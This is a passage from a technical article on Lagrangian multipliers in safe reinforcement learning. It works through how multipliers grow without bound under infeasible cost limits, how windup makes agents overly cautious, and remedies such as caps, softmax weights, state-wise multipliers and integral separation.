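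The character moves around an arena with patches of lava. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching a green tile, plus small rewards for getting closer. For the first 7.5 million training steps, a constraint required it never to touch the ground. The character can jump but not fly, so no policy can satisfy this constraint. For the last 2.5 million steps, a feasible constraint replaced the impossible one. The multiplier on the impossible constraint kept rising. The prediction error of the critic, a network that estimates future rewards and costs, diverged, and the character's performance collapsed.

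In the listed arena settings, Adam updates the multiplier every 2,000 steps with a step size of 0.03, so 3,750 updates could raise it to about 110. Future costs have a discount factor of 0.9 per step, so a character that is always on the ground would face a penalty of about 1,100, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the tile. The feasible phase lasts only 1,250 updates, which is too few to bring such a multiplier back to zero.

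### What carries over to PPO and TRPO

Roy and colleagues used SAC, not PPO or TRPO. The multiplier should also grow under PPO and TRPO, because its growth depends only on its update rule, but the critic might not diverge.

It is unclear why the critic diverged even in SAC. Roy and colleagues train separate critics for the reward and for each cost, so a larger multiplier doesn't change the rewards and costs that the critics predict. One possible explanation is SAC's bonus for varied actions, which is part of every critic's training target. A huge penalty pushes the policy towards extreme, nearly fixed actions. Standard SAC then gives the bonus more weight to restore variety, which could make the targets diverge.

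PPO and TRPO normally have no such bonus in their critics' targets, and they also limit policy changes. Multiplying the whole objective by 1,000 doesn't change TRPO's policy update. With these algorithms, an infeasible limit is more likely to produce a policy that stays numerically stable but is barely optimized for reward.

### Proof that the multiplier keeps growing

Suppose every policy exceeds the cost limit by at least some δ > 0. The plain gradient update then gives

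λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + η(J_C − d)) ≥ λ_k + ηδ

so after k updates the multiplier is at least λ₀ + kηδ, which has no upper bound. If the algorithm estimates the cost from a noisy batch of episodes, a single update may lower λ, but the same inequality holds on average.

Without the minimum gap δ, λ might not grow without bound. For example, violations of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on would add up to 2, so λ would level off after rising by 2η.

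The proof requires the gap only for the policies the agent tries. A feasible limit can still make the multiplier grow throughout training if the agent never finds a policy that meets it. Roy and colleagues designed their experiment to imitate a milder case, in which the agent takes a long time to learn to obey a rule. Tessler and colleagues exclude both possibilities in their convergence proof by assuming that every local minimum of the cost meets the limit, so an agent reducing its cost cannot get stuck above the limit.

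In the three-behaviour example with a limit of 4, δ is 1. With a step size of 0.001 and a starting value of 0, a robot that always adopts the preferred behaviour goes through these stages:

| Updates so far | λ | Preferred behaviour | Violation | Next increase in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Fast | 46 | 0.046 |
| 3 | 0.138 | Careful | 6 | 0.006 |
| 181 | 1.206 | Standing still | 1 | 0.001 |
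| 10,000 | 11.0 | Standing still | 1 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 101.0 | Standing still | 1 | 0.001 |

The robot gives up a return of 6 to lower its cost from 10 to 5, which still exceeds the limit. After update 181, only the multiplier changes.

The multiplier also grows under other update rules. In the PID update, the accumulated sum rises by at least δ each time. With Adam, which SafePO uses, the multiplier rises about as fast when the limit is out of reach by 0.01 as when it is out of reach by 100. At SafePO's step size of 0.035, 500 updates would raise the multiplier by about 17.5.

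### A dual problem with no minimum

The multiplier update adjusts λ to minimise the largest value of the Lagrangian across policies, but under an infeasible limit that value has no minimum. With a limit of 4, the Lagrangian is 10 − 46λ for fast driving, 6 − 6λ for careful driving and −λ for standing still. Above λ = 1.2, the largest of the three is −λ, which decreases without bound as λ grows.

The same holds in general. If no policy earns more than R_max and every policy exceeds the limit by at least δ, then

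max over π of L(π, λ) ≤ R_max − λδ

and the right-hand side goes to minus infinity. For a feasible limit, each λ gives an upper bound on the best feasible return. Here the bounds fall without end because there is no feasible return for them to stay above. The limit also lies to the left of the point where the return-cost curve begins, so the curve has no slope there and λ* doesn't exist. The update works as designed, but it is descending a function that has no bottom.

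### Divergence and inaction

An infeasible limit can ruin a run in two ways. Training can diverge numerically, with growing penalties producing ever larger updates until the networks stop working, as in the Ubisoft experiment. Training can also remain stable while the agent learns to minimise cost and ignore reward. Many robots do this by standing still, but in the arena, where the rule was never to touch the ground, the agent would presumably jump as often as possible.

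Dividing the objective by 1 + λ keeps the updates bounded, but the weight of reward still falls from 45% at λ = 1.2 to 8% at λ = 11 and 1% at λ = 101, so the objective approaches pure cost minimisation. In an exact calculation, even a weight of 1% would make the agent choose the most rewarding of several equally safe policies. In practice, noise in the cost estimates can easily outweigh the reward term.

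An agent can also stop acting without an extreme multiplier. The robot in the example stops driving at λ = 1.2, when reward still has almost half the weight.

Whether inaction is a failure depends on the task. If no policy is safe enough, the designer may want the safest one available. But if they set the limit at 4 because they misjudged how often objects bump into a stationary robot, they would probably prefer careful driving.

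### Softmax weights and bounded multipliers

Roy and colleagues replace the multipliers with softmax weights, which are always positive and add up to 1. Each constraint k has an adjustable parameter z_k, and the reward has a parameter a₀:

λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The reward gets the remaining weight, λ₀ = 1 − (λ₁ + … + λ_K). When Roy and colleagues repeated the impossible-constraint experiment with these weights, the multiplier and the critic's error stayed bounded.

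With a single constraint, using softmax weights is equivalent to dividing by 1 + λ, where λ = exp(z₁ − a₀). If a₀ is 0, raising z₁ from 0 to 5 raises the constraint's weight from 50% to 99.3%. Neither weight can exceed 1, but the ratio of the constraint's weight to the reward's has no upper limit. Under plain gradient steps, z₁ rises more and more slowly as the constraint's weight approaches 1, but once the ratio is large, it still grows by nearly ηδ per update. Softmax weights therefore prevent numerical divergence, but the agent can still become inactive.

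Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues at DeepMind had met the same instability in *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019). Their agent must earn a minimum reward while keeping a cost, such as energy use, as low as possible, so the multiplier applies to the reward rather than the cost. An untrained agent starts out below the minimum, and the multiplier can become very large before the agent learns the task. Bohez and colleagues note that this can destabilise training, because most actor-critic methods are especially sensitive to large values and large swings.

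They also use weights of λ/(1 + λ) and 1/(1 + λ), but they adjust the logarithm of λ and keep it within fixed bounds. They set the upper bound so that the cost always has a weight of at least ε. With ε = 0.01, for example, λ can't exceed 99. Training starts at this upper bound, so the agent learns the task first and reduces the cost later.

In one test, a real robot arm had to reach a target position while keeping a cube visible to a camera 95% of the time. For about the first 200 training steps, nearly all the weight was on visibility. Once the arm met that requirement, the weights shifted to about 80% for reaching and 20% for visibility. The large multiplier early in training did no lasting harm because the requirement was feasible and the agent soon met it.

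### Hard caps

The simplest remedy is to cap the multiplier. OmniSafe's *Lagrange Multiplier* documentation lists a cap as an optional setting with no default value, so the multiplier can grow without bound unless the user sets one. If the user does, the OmniSafe code lowers any higher value to the cap after each update.

| Method | Are the policy's updates bounded? | Largest weight of the constraint relative to the main objective |
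|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multiplier | No | No maximum |
| Division by 1 + λ | Yes | No maximum |
| Softmax weights | Yes | No maximum |
| Bohez and colleagues' bounded weights | Yes | (1 − ε)/ε |
| Hard cap λ_max | Yes | λ_max |

Under an infeasible limit, the plain gradient update reaches the cap after at most (λ_max − λ₀)/(ηδ) updates, rounded up, and stays there. The agent then maximises J_R − λ_max J_C, which is ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty, and the cost limit no longer affects its behaviour. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this. If feasibility isn't assured, they treat the constraint as a regulariser, a term that influences the policy without guaranteeing that it meets the limit, and λ_max sets the term's maximum strength.

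In the example with a limit of 4, a multiplier cap of 0.05 makes the robot drive fast, a cap of 1 makes it drive carefully, and a cap of 2 makes it stand still. A limit of 3 or 0 would give the same three results. The designer therefore still has to choose a penalty weight by hand, which the Lagrangian method was supposed to make unnecessary.

Capping the multiplier below λ* also lets the agent break a feasible limit indefinitely. At a limit of 8, λ* is 1.2, so a cap of 1 leaves the robot driving carefully at a cost of 10. The training log would look the same at the infeasible limit of 4, with the multiplier at its cap and the cost steady at 10.

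Raising the cap to 2 distinguishes the two cases. At the limit of 8, the multiplier now settles around 1.2, and the robot alternates between careful driving and standing still, with an average cost of about 8. At the limit of 4, the multiplier rises to the new cap of 2, and the robot stands still at a cost of 5. Training an agent only to minimise cost is a more direct test, because it estimates the lowest achievable cost without any multiplier. Neither test is conclusive, since an agent may fail to find a safe policy even if one exists.

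In *Issues about cup*, a report on SafePO's GitHub page, the user GoodEureka writes that the multiplier in SafePO's version of CUP very quickly reaches its maximum of 0.2. According to the report, the algorithm then fails to reduce cost effectively and behaves much like unconstrained PPO. The cap may be too low, but this is one user's experience, and the cap may not be the only cause. GoodEureka also reports that a limit on policy changes usually stops CUP's cost-correction stage after a single update.

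### Five feasible constraints and an idle agent

An agent can also neglect its task when all its limits are feasible. Roy and colleagues gave their character five rules, each limiting the share of time steps it could spend in a given state. It could spend at most 40% off the ground, 10% not looking at a marker, and 1% each in lava, above a speed limit and below a minimum energy level.

They first showed how hard it is to enforce such rules with fixed penalties. For each of three rules (marker, lava and energy), they tried seven penalty weights from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With only the marker rule, the agent obeyed the rule at all seven weights and also performed well on the task at many of them. With the marker and lava rules together, only two of 49 combinations produced an agent that obeyed both rules and performed well. With all three rules, none of the 343 combinations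 did.

Self-adjusting softmax weights handled each of the five rules separately within 3 million training steps. When Roy and colleagues imposed all five together for 10 million steps, the agent learned to obey them but failed completely to reach the tile. It settled into a trivial behaviour that satisfied the rules, because almost any attempt to move towards the tile would have broken one of them.

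The softmax weights probably contributed, because reward and all the constraints share a total weight of 1. If a₀ is 0 and each of the five constraint parameters is 2, reward has only 2.6% of the weight. The published formula also keeps these parameters from going below 0, so with a₀ = 0, reward could never have more than a sixth of the weight, even if the agent satisfied every constraint. Ordinary multipliers would fall to zero in that case and leave reward with full weight.

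Roy and colleagues solved the problem by adding a sixth constraint, that the agent must reach its goal in at least 99% of episodes. Standing idle then violated a constraint too, so the weight on success grew until the agent started to move, even if it broke other rules for a while. By the end of training, the agent reached the goal and obeyed all five original rules. It was therefore possible to obey those rules while reaching the goal, but the idle agent had not found a policy that did both.

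Success is a sparse signal, because an agent learns nothing from it until it reaches the goal. The best version therefore weights the main reward, which includes small rewards for getting closer, by the larger of λ₀ and the success constraint's weight. Roy and colleagues call this a bootstrap constraint, and the agent learns much faster with it. It also worked when they replaced SAC with TD3, another algorithm that learns from stored experience.

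A success constraint can also be infeasible. If the agent could never succeed in more than 90% of episodes, requiring 99% would make the success weight grow until it outweighed the safety rules. Roy and colleagues required only 80% success in a much larger game world with buildings, mountains and jump pads. The agent also had to follow four other rules, and it met all the requirements with up to 50 million training steps.

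In his thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) acknowledges that training takes longer when the weights have to adapt. He argues that designers still save time overall because they redesign the reward fewer times. The results with fixed penalties support this argument, at least for tasks with several rules.

### A separate multiplier for each state

A limit on average cost can be feasible even if some starting states make cost unavoidable. A car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If an obstacle is 30 metres ahead, no policy can avoid a crash by braking, but the same car may be safe in most other states.

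Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, therefore apply the cost limit to every starting state separately. A neural network takes the state s as input and outputs a multiplier λ(s). The update raises λ(s) when the expected future cost from that state is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. In theory, the multiplier ends up in one of three conditions:

| Multiplier λ(s) | Meaning |
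|---|---|
| Zero | The agent can stay under the limit from this state without giving up reward |
| Positive and finite | The limit is feasible but restricts what the agent can do |
| Growing without bound | No policy can meet the limit from this state |

The third row follows from the same argument as for a single multiplier and requires the same minimum gap δ. Here the multiplier's growth is useful as a warning because it identifies the states from which safety is impossible, though the same growth would ruin an ordinary training run.

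A network can't output an infinite multiplier, so Ma and colleagues treat any multiplier above 2 as infinite in their Safety Gym tests. In one episode of the Button task, the multiplier exceeded 2 when moving blocks were in the robot's way, and the robot turned and waited. Once the blocks had moved, the multiplier dropped to a moderate value while the robot drove around some fixed obstacles, then fell to zero near the goal.

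This example is encouraging, but the threshold of 2 could misclassify states. Ma and colleagues chose it from the scale of the estimated rewards and costs. Multiplying all rewards by ten would make the correct finite multipliers ten times larger, so some feasible states would look infeasible. An infeasible state that the agent rarely visits could look feasible, because its multiplier may not have had enough updates to pass the threshold.

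Ma and colleagues compared their method with the usual Lagrangian algorithms on two Safety Gym tasks. At most 10% of steps were allowed to be unsafe, and an episode that exceeded this limit counted as dangerous.

| Task | Method | Return | Unsafe steps | Dangerous episodes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Button | Feasible Actor-Critic | 17.1 | 6.4% | 3 |
| Point, Button | TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 | 10.5% | 52 |
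| Point, Button | PPO-Lagrangian | 20.5 | 11.1% | 66 |
| Car, Goal | Feasible Actor-Critic | 7.5 | 6.1% | 8 |
| Car, Goal | TRPO-Lagrangian | 12.5 | 12.3% | 69 |
| Car, Goal | PPO-Lagrangian | 11.0 | 9.8% | 47 |

Some of the large drop in dangerous episodes may come from a lower average cost, because Feasible Actor-Critic stayed well below 10% while the other two were close to or above it. Running PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 6% would make the comparison fairer.

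The lower returns are to be expected from a stricter requirement. Ma and colleagues state a theorem that the best return under their state-by-state limits is at least as high as under a limit on the average. But they also prove that, if every starting state is feasible, any policy that meets the state-by-state limits meets the average limit too. In that case, the best return under the state-by-state limits can't exceed the best return under the average limit.

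Ma and colleagues acknowledge that multiplier networks can be unstable. They wait to train the multiplier network until the estimated cost is close to the limit, which also prevents large multipliers from building up early. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for the instability. A network generalises between similar states, so a high multiplier for a dangerous state can raise the multipliers for safe states nearby. And once the agent learns to avoid a danger, the network trains less on the states around it and may no longer assign them the penalty they need.

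Bohez and colleagues got better results with a simulated four-legged robot that had to maintain a speed of at least 0.5 metres per second. With a single multiplier, the robot alternated between walking too slowly and too fast. With a multiplier for each state, it followed the target speed more closely, and the multipliers were lower on average. Their bounds on the multiplier may have helped.

Zhang and colleagues add a penalty proportional to the square of the violation, which responds immediately while the multiplier is still catching up. They also stop updating the multiplier network by gradient ascent. Instead, they calculate a target for each state and train the network to predict it:

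target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s))

Here ρ is the strength of the squared penalty and F(s) measures the future violation from state s, so it is positive if the agent will break the safety rule. In the paper's experiments, this method stabilised training and gave better safety and returns than earlier methods. But in a state where F(s) is at least δ under every policy, each new target is at least ρδ above the current multiplier. The multiplier keeps growing there even when training is stable, so the network still needs a cap or a threshold for states from which safety is impossible.

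## Limits near the lowest achievable cost: policies that stay too cautious

A limit just above the lowest achievable cost is feasible, so an agent can bring its cost below the limit, and the multiplier can then fall. But the multiplier can take longer than the training run to fall, and until it does, the agent is more cautious than the limit requires.

Suppose the robot in the three-behaviour example learns slowly and keeps driving fast while the plain gradient update, with a step size of 0.035, raises the multiplier to 35. The robot then learns to stand still, at a cost of 5, and standing still remains its best option until the multiplier drops below 1.2.

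| Limit | Rise per update (fast) | Updates to reach 35 | Fall per update (standing still) | Updates to fall below 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.875 | 40 | 0.7 | about 48 |
| 5.1 | 1.57 | about 22 | 0.0035 | about 9,700 |

This is an extreme case of windup. The multiplier rises in proportion to the violation, which can be large, but falls in proportion to the distance below the limit, which can't exceed the slack. At the limit of 5.1 the slack is 0.1, so undoing one update made at 44.9 over the limit takes 449 updates with the agent standing still. A smaller step size doesn't change that ratio, because it slows the rise and the fall equally. A proportional term also helps little, because with a gain of 0.02 it lowers the multiplier by only 0.002 when the cost is 0.1 under the limit.

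With Adam, the multiplier would rise to only a little over 1 after the same 22 updates of fast driving. But it would also come down slowly, because the large early violations would keep each downward step smaller than 0.001 even after 1,000 updates.

### A required safety probability of 0.999

Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, encountered this asymmetry with a simulated car rewarded for following another car quickly and closely. The gap had to stay above 2 metres for 40 consecutive steps (four seconds), with a probability of at least 0.999 in one test and 0.9 in another.

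A required safety probability can be written as a cost limit. If an episode costs 1 when the gap shrinks to 2 metres at any point and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of an unsafe episode, and the limit is 0.001. Cost can't be negative, so a policy can be at most 0.001 below the limit. An early policy that is safe half the time adds 0.499 to the accumulated sum at each update, while a perfectly safe policy subtracts only 0.001, so it takes 499 perfectly safe updates to undo one of the early ones.

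Peng and colleagues assume that the designer has a model of how the cars move, including the randomness. At each update they simulate 4,096 episodes and count the safe ones, so the limit of 0.001 allows about four unsafe episodes. To work out how policy changes affect safety, they replace the yes-or-no safety test with a smooth function and differentiate through the simulation. This version reached the required safety within about 250 updates, at least five times faster than a version based on PPO. An accumulated sum of 1 would take 1,000 updates to disappear, about four times as long as the car needed to become safe.

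Their multiplier, λ, follows the PID update without the derivative term. It equals 15 times the current violation plus 0.6 times the accumulated sum of violations, with a floor at zero. They divide the policy's objective by 1 + λ.

### Pausing the sum during large violations

Their remedy is a technique from control engineering called integral separation. The sum counts violations of up to 0.05 in full, counts 30% of any violation between 0.05 and 0.2, and ignores violations above 0.2. The following illustration applies this rule to a policy that becomes safe over seven updates, with a required probability of 0.999:

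| Safety probability | Violation | Ordinary sum | Share counted | Sum with pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.599 | 0.599 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.399 | 0.998 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.249 | 1.247 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.149 | 1.396 | 30% | 0.045 |
| 0.93 | 0.069 | 1.465 | 30% | 0.065 |
| 0.97 | 0.029 | 1.494 | 100% | 0.094 |
| 1.00 | −0.001 | 1.493 | 100% | 0.093 |

From here, the ordinary sum takes about 1,490 more perfectly safe updates to reach zero, and the sum with pausing takes about 93. Both fall by 0.001 per update, but pausing leaves a much smaller sum to remove. The agent is still penalized during the pause, because the proportional term alone gives a multiplier of about 9 when the safety probability is 0.4.

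Peng and colleagues compared the full method with a purely proportional penalty and with the plain gradient update, using five runs each. The full method met both requirements without regular swings and earned more reward than the plain gradient update. The proportional penalty missed both requirements at both gains tested, 12 and 80. At a gain of 12 it earned the most reward, but only by breaking the limit. The plain gradient update mostly met the requirements, but its safety probability oscillated when the requirement was 0.9.

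That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pause, since the full method also has a proportional term. A separate test does, by running the method with and without pausing from five deliberately unsafe starting policies, with a requirement of 0.999. Without pausing, the sum rose sharply, the car soon became 100% safe, and the reward then stayed poor while the sum slowly fell. With pausing, the problem disappeared. Because the starting policies were chosen to provoke windup, the test confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how often windup occurs in ordinary runs.

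The method was not very sensitive to its settings. Across 13 combinations, which varied each gain over a sixteenfold range, average reward stayed between 21.25 and 23.01 and average safety probability between 88.2% and 91.6%. But these runs required a safety probability of 0.9. At that level, a perfectly safe policy lowers the sum by 0.1 per update, a hundred times faster than at 0.999. The runs also did not vary the two violation thresholds, which depend on the units of cost.

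A real wheeled robot then used a policy trained this way to follow a straight path while avoiding a moving obstacle with a required probability of 0.99. The robot passed a slow obstacle, waited for a fast one, and, in two of the five test scenarios, got around an obstacle deliberately steered into its way. Five scenarios are too few to verify a probability of 0.99, and the test did not include a comparison without pausing.

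Pausing the sum during large violations can leave the average cost above the limit, a drawback that doesn't appear in these experiments. The ordinary sum counts every violation, which brings the average cost back to the limit. In the three-behaviour example, suppose the limit is 25 and the sum ignores any violation above 10. With a proportional gain of 0.02, fast driving gives a multiplier of 0.5, so the robot drives carefully next. It is then 15 under the limit, the multiplier returns to zero, and the robot drives fast again. The sum never grows, and the average cost stays at 30. With a gain of 0.001, the multiplier stays at 0.025 and the robot never slows down. The thresholds therefore have to be well above the violations that remain late in training.

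### The steep part of the return-cost curve

Even without windup, staying too far below a strict limit sacrifices a lot of return. In the example, undershooting a limit of 25 by 1 lowers the return by 0.1 from a possible 7.5, while undershooting a limit of 8 by 1 lowers it by 1.2 from a possible 3.6, a loss of a third. In the Leiden experiments, return rose similarly steeply with cost in parts of the low-cost range in Circle and Hopper.

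Not every task has one. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, trained agents with a world model, a network that predicts future observations, rewards and costs. Compared with DreamerV3, a similar agent that ignores cost, their agent gave up little:

| Task | DreamerV3 return (cost) | SafeDreamer return (cost) | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car racing seen from above (a skid costs 1) | 775.1 (580.1) | 763.1 (0.04) | 1.5% |
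| Formula One track, from camera images | 32.2 (56.4) | 25.3 (0.43) | 21% |

In the Point robot's level-1 Goal and Push tasks, SafeDreamer matched DreamerV3's reward while incurring almost no safety cost. High reward must therefore be achievable in those tasks even with a cost limit near zero, at least for an agent with front and rear cameras.

### Errors in the cost estimates

Huang and colleagues attribute the poor results of Lagrangian methods at low limits to inaccurate cost critics. An error of a given size matters more when the limit is low. For example, overestimating cost by 0.002 per step adds 2 to the estimate for a 1,000-step episode, which is 8% of a limit of 25 but all of a limit of 2.

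Huang and colleagues also lowered the limit from 25 to 2 for the older methods in their comparison. In the Goal task with the Point and Car robots, the methods without a world model reduced their costs but earned little reward. This fits the explanation but doesn't confirm it, because a world model also lets an agent learn from imagined experience, which they give as the reason for the gap in these two tasks. One version of their method also caps the multiplier at 0.1, which rules out serious windup.

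Errors in the critic's cost predictions can cause more harm if they also affect the multiplier. PPO-Lagrangian in the common libraries updates the multiplier from the measured episode cost, so the multiplier falls when the agent is safe, whatever the critic predicts. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) updates it from the critic's prediction instead. Its driving tasks aim for zero unsafe steps, and it sets the limit to 0.1 on a discounted sum of costs with γ = 0.99. An overestimate of 0.001 per step adds up to 0.1, the entire limit, so a slightly larger error would raise the multiplier even if the car never did anything unsafe.

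Their results include one clear case in which the Lagrangian agent lost reward without becoming safer. In a task with a speed limit and 500 steps per episode, it had a reward of 565.5 and a cost of 7.3, while an agent with a fixed penalty weight had a reward of 684.9 and a cost of 5.4, so the strict limit can't explain the Lagrangian agent's lower reward. In a traffic simulation, the two agents succeeded about equally often (74% and 73% of episodes), but the Lagrangian agent had about twice the cost (9.2 against 4.3). A badly adjusted multiplier can therefore reduce reward in one task and safety in another.

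The fixed penalty in that comparison is 5 × max(0, predicted cost − limit). It is zero below the limit and doesn't accumulate past violations, so it can't wind up. In theory, it has the same solutions as the constrained problem if its weight is at least λ*. In the experiments, too small a weight could leave the cost too high, while sufficiently large weights gave almost identical learning curves.

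### Lost exploration

An agent that has learned to stand still may keep doing so after the multiplier has come down, as with a multiplier that starts too high. Its low cost then keeps the multiplier low, but the agent still does not resume its task.

The evidence for this cause is indirect. Roy and colleagues' idle video-game character could have reached its goal without breaking the rules, since it later did so. To keep their agent from becoming too conservative, Huang and colleagues train a second policy on reward alone, which proposes some of the action sequences that their planner considers. They used this policy only with sensor readings, not with camera images, and didn't report how the agent performs without it.

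Cautious exploration doesn't always suppress learning. In *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a simulated car sampled several actions at each step and took the one with the lowest predicted cost. Choosing among ten actions instead of one cut violations during training from 109 to 60. Adding a term that made the cost estimates pessimistic cut them further, to 20, and reward improved. The cost limit was 25, though, which left the car room to keep moving.

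### Limits of zero

At a limit of zero, an ordinary accumulated sum can't fall, so a few collisions early in training leave a penalty that lasts for the rest of the run. Pausing the sum during large violations reduces this penalty but can't remove it.

A cost limit of zero can also stop a planner from pursuing reward. At every step, SafeDreamer's planner simulates 500 or more action sequences in the world model, each 15 steps long, and estimates the episode cost of each. If enough sequences have an estimate below the limit, it searches among them for high reward. Otherwise, it ranks all the sequences by cost alone. The estimated cost can be slightly above zero even in a perfectly safe state, so with a limit of zero, every sequence can fail the test, leaving the planner to minimise cost and ignore the task. Huang and colleagues therefore set the limit to 2 when the agent learned from images.

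For tasks with sensor readings, they calculated the cost from the predicted observations instead of using the network's cost prediction, and they did set the limit to zero. This supports their explanation better than the comparison with older methods does, because it links the lowest workable limit to how the agent estimates cost. A version without a planner could also work with a zero limit on some image tasks, but it needed more training data.

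An algorithm can fail to meet a zero cost limit even when the limit is feasible. Huang and colleagues point out that their agents start each episode in a safe place and could simply stay there. This would keep the cost at zero in tasks where nothing moves towards the robot. Yet earlier algorithms needed a lot of training to reach zero cost, and in some tasks never did.

### Averaging past violations instead of adding them up

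Zhang, Lin and colleagues propose a different remedy for tight limits and unsafe early policies. They replace the accumulated sum with a weighted average:

I ← I + w(Δ − I)

Here Δ is the current violation and w is a constant between 0 and 1. With w = 0.1, each update moves the stored value 10% of the way towards the current violation, so older violations count for less over time. The stored value can't exceed the largest violation so far.

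In the three-behaviour example with a limit of 5.1, 22 updates of fast driving raise an ordinary sum to about 988. Standing still then takes about 9,900 updates to bring the sum back to zero. The weighted average reaches about 40 and is back at zero after about 57 updates. The weighted average also fades when the limit is zero.

But as old violations fade from the average, so does the penalty needed to hold the cost at the limit. If the violation stays constant at Δ, I becomes equal to Δ and the multiplier becomes (K_P + K_I)Δ, so the multiplier stays positive only if the violation persists. If the right multiplier is 0.1 and the two gains add up to 0.02, the cost settles 5 above the limit. A purely proportional penalty has the same weakness.

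The experiment can't show how much this matters, because it used a limit of 25 rather than a tight one. On the Car robot's level-1 Goal task, Zhang and colleagues report that the weighted average met the limit with good reward, while the ordinary PID update often broke the limit and had erratic reward. Their pseudocode also differs from their formula by replacing Δ − I with zero whenever that difference is negative, which would prevent the stored value from ever falling. The formula is therefore the better guide for reimplementing the method.

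### Anti-windup rules from 2026

Engineers use the term anti-windup for rules that stop a controller from accumulating error when its output has already hit a bound. In safe reinforcement learning, the term covers rules with quite different effects. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) applies it to a floor that keeps the accumulated sum from going below zero. Stooke and colleagues' update already had that floor, which neither prevents nor corrects a sum that is too high.

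In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) keep the multiplier between 0 and 50. They leave the stored sum unchanged when an update would push the multiplier past either bound and the current violation pushes in the same direction. They prove that the sum can't grow during such a period, but state that this doesn't prove that the multiplier or the policy converges.

The rule has no effect between the bounds, where most of the harmful windup near a strict limit would occur. Their controller adds its three PID terms to the previous multiplier, so a positive sum keeps raising the multiplier even after the violation ends. With their gains, ten updates at 1 over the limit raise the multiplier from 0 to about 3. If the cost then settles at 0.1 below the limit, the multiplier keeps rising for about 90 updates, to about 11, without coming near the cap.

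Their experiments mainly concern the opposite bound. The cost limit for the three robot navigation tasks was 0.65 per step, well above the final average costs of 0.10 to 0.15, and the multiplier was positive in only 14% of logged updates across all five tasks. For most of training, then, the rule probably kept the sum from drifting so far below zero that the response to a new violation would be delayed. Removing the rule raised the highest cost seen in 20 test episodes from 0.41 to 0.67 in Button, from 0.52 to 0.55 in Push and from 0.007 to 0.008 in Hopper. Each figure is an average over five runs, and the runs varied so much that Hou and colleagues don't claim a significant difference. The increases are still consistent with a sum stuck below zero, which makes an agent too bold rather than too cautious.

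Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues (2026), in *SPPID*, have a stronger theorem. They study constrained optimisation in general, with a multiplier μ and a stored value ξ that change continuously over time:

μ = max(0, ξ + k_p g), and ξ changes at the rate k_i(μ − ξ)

Here g is the violation, and k_p and k_i are gains. As long as μ is positive, ξ rises or falls in proportion to g, as in an ordinary sum. Once the agent is far enough below the limit for μ to reach zero, ξ shrinks towards zero at a rate proportional to its size, and it can't fall below zero.

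Whether this fixes windup depends on how far the cost is below the limit. Suppose ξ is 35 and k_p is 2. If the cost is 20 below the limit, ξ + k_p g is −5, so the penalty disappears immediately. If the cost is only 0.1 below the limit, the multiplier is 34.8 and falls as slowly as before.

Centorrino and colleagues prove that their method converges to the set of optimal solutions if the problem is convex and some point lies strictly within every limit. The theorem holds for any positive gains but doesn't give the time a large stored value takes to fall when the slack is small. It doesn't apply to a cost limit of zero, because no policy can have a negative cost. Training a neural network policy isn't a convex problem, and none of their three numerical examples involves reinforcement learning.

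| Rule | Limits the build-up | Fall once the agent is safe | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing during large violations | Yes, above a chosen violation | At most the slack per update | None proved |
| Weighted average | Yes, at the largest past violation | A fixed fraction of the gap per update | None proved |
| BCPPO's freeze | Only while the multiplier is at a bound | Depends on the slack | The sum can't grow while the multiplier is at a bound |
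| SPPID | No | Fast only if the slack is large | Convergence for convex problems with a strictly feasible point |

### Too cautious, or right for a strict limit?

A robot that hardly moves may be doing what the limit requires. At a limit of 5.1, the best plan in the three-behaviour example is to drive carefully in 2% of episodes and stand still in the rest, which gives a return of 0.12. A robot that always stands still therefore earns only 0.12 less per episode than the best plan, even if the multiplier takes 9,700 updates to fall. At a limit of 25, the difference is 7.5.

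The training log gives a first indication of whether a policy is too cautious. At an optimal solution, either the cost is at the limit or the multiplier is zero, a condition called complementary slackness.

| Episode cost | Multiplier | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Below the limit | Well above zero, falling slowly | Windup |
| Below the limit | Zero, with a low return | Lost exploration or poor learning |
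| At the limit | Positive and steady | A strict limit, or a poor policy at that cost |

A designer can't tell from the log which of the two explanations in the last row is correct. That requires comparing the agent's return with the best return any known policy earns within the same limit, which can be read from a measured return-cost curve. A single agent that earns more within the limit is enough to show that the first one is too cautious. In Hou and colleagues' Goal runs, for instance, their version of an algorithm called WCSAC had a return of −0.01 at a cost of 0.006 per step. Another algorithm earned 17.1 at a cost of 0.021, still far below the limit of 0.65, so the limit was not what kept WCSAC's return near zero.

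Near a strict limit, this comparison needs many test episodes. A policy with a safety probability of 0.999 has about a 90% chance of completing 100 episodes without an unsafe one, so it would usually look the same as a perfectly safe policy. Over 4,096 episodes, that chance drops to under 2%.

If no better agent is available, the designer can continue training from the cautious policy with a much lower multiplier. The old policy was too cautious if the return rises while the cost stays within the limit. If the agent keeps standing still, the test is inconclusive, because the agent may have stopped trying other actions.

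## Letting an unreachable limit relax: two methods

A cap or softmax weights can keep training stable under an infeasible limit, but they don't determine how far above the limit the cost should end up. Two other methods are designed for limits that may be unreachable. One adjusts the multiplier's step size, which can shrink until the multiplier stops growing. The other raises the limit itself, with a penalty for doing so that the designer sets.

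### Learning the multiplier's step size

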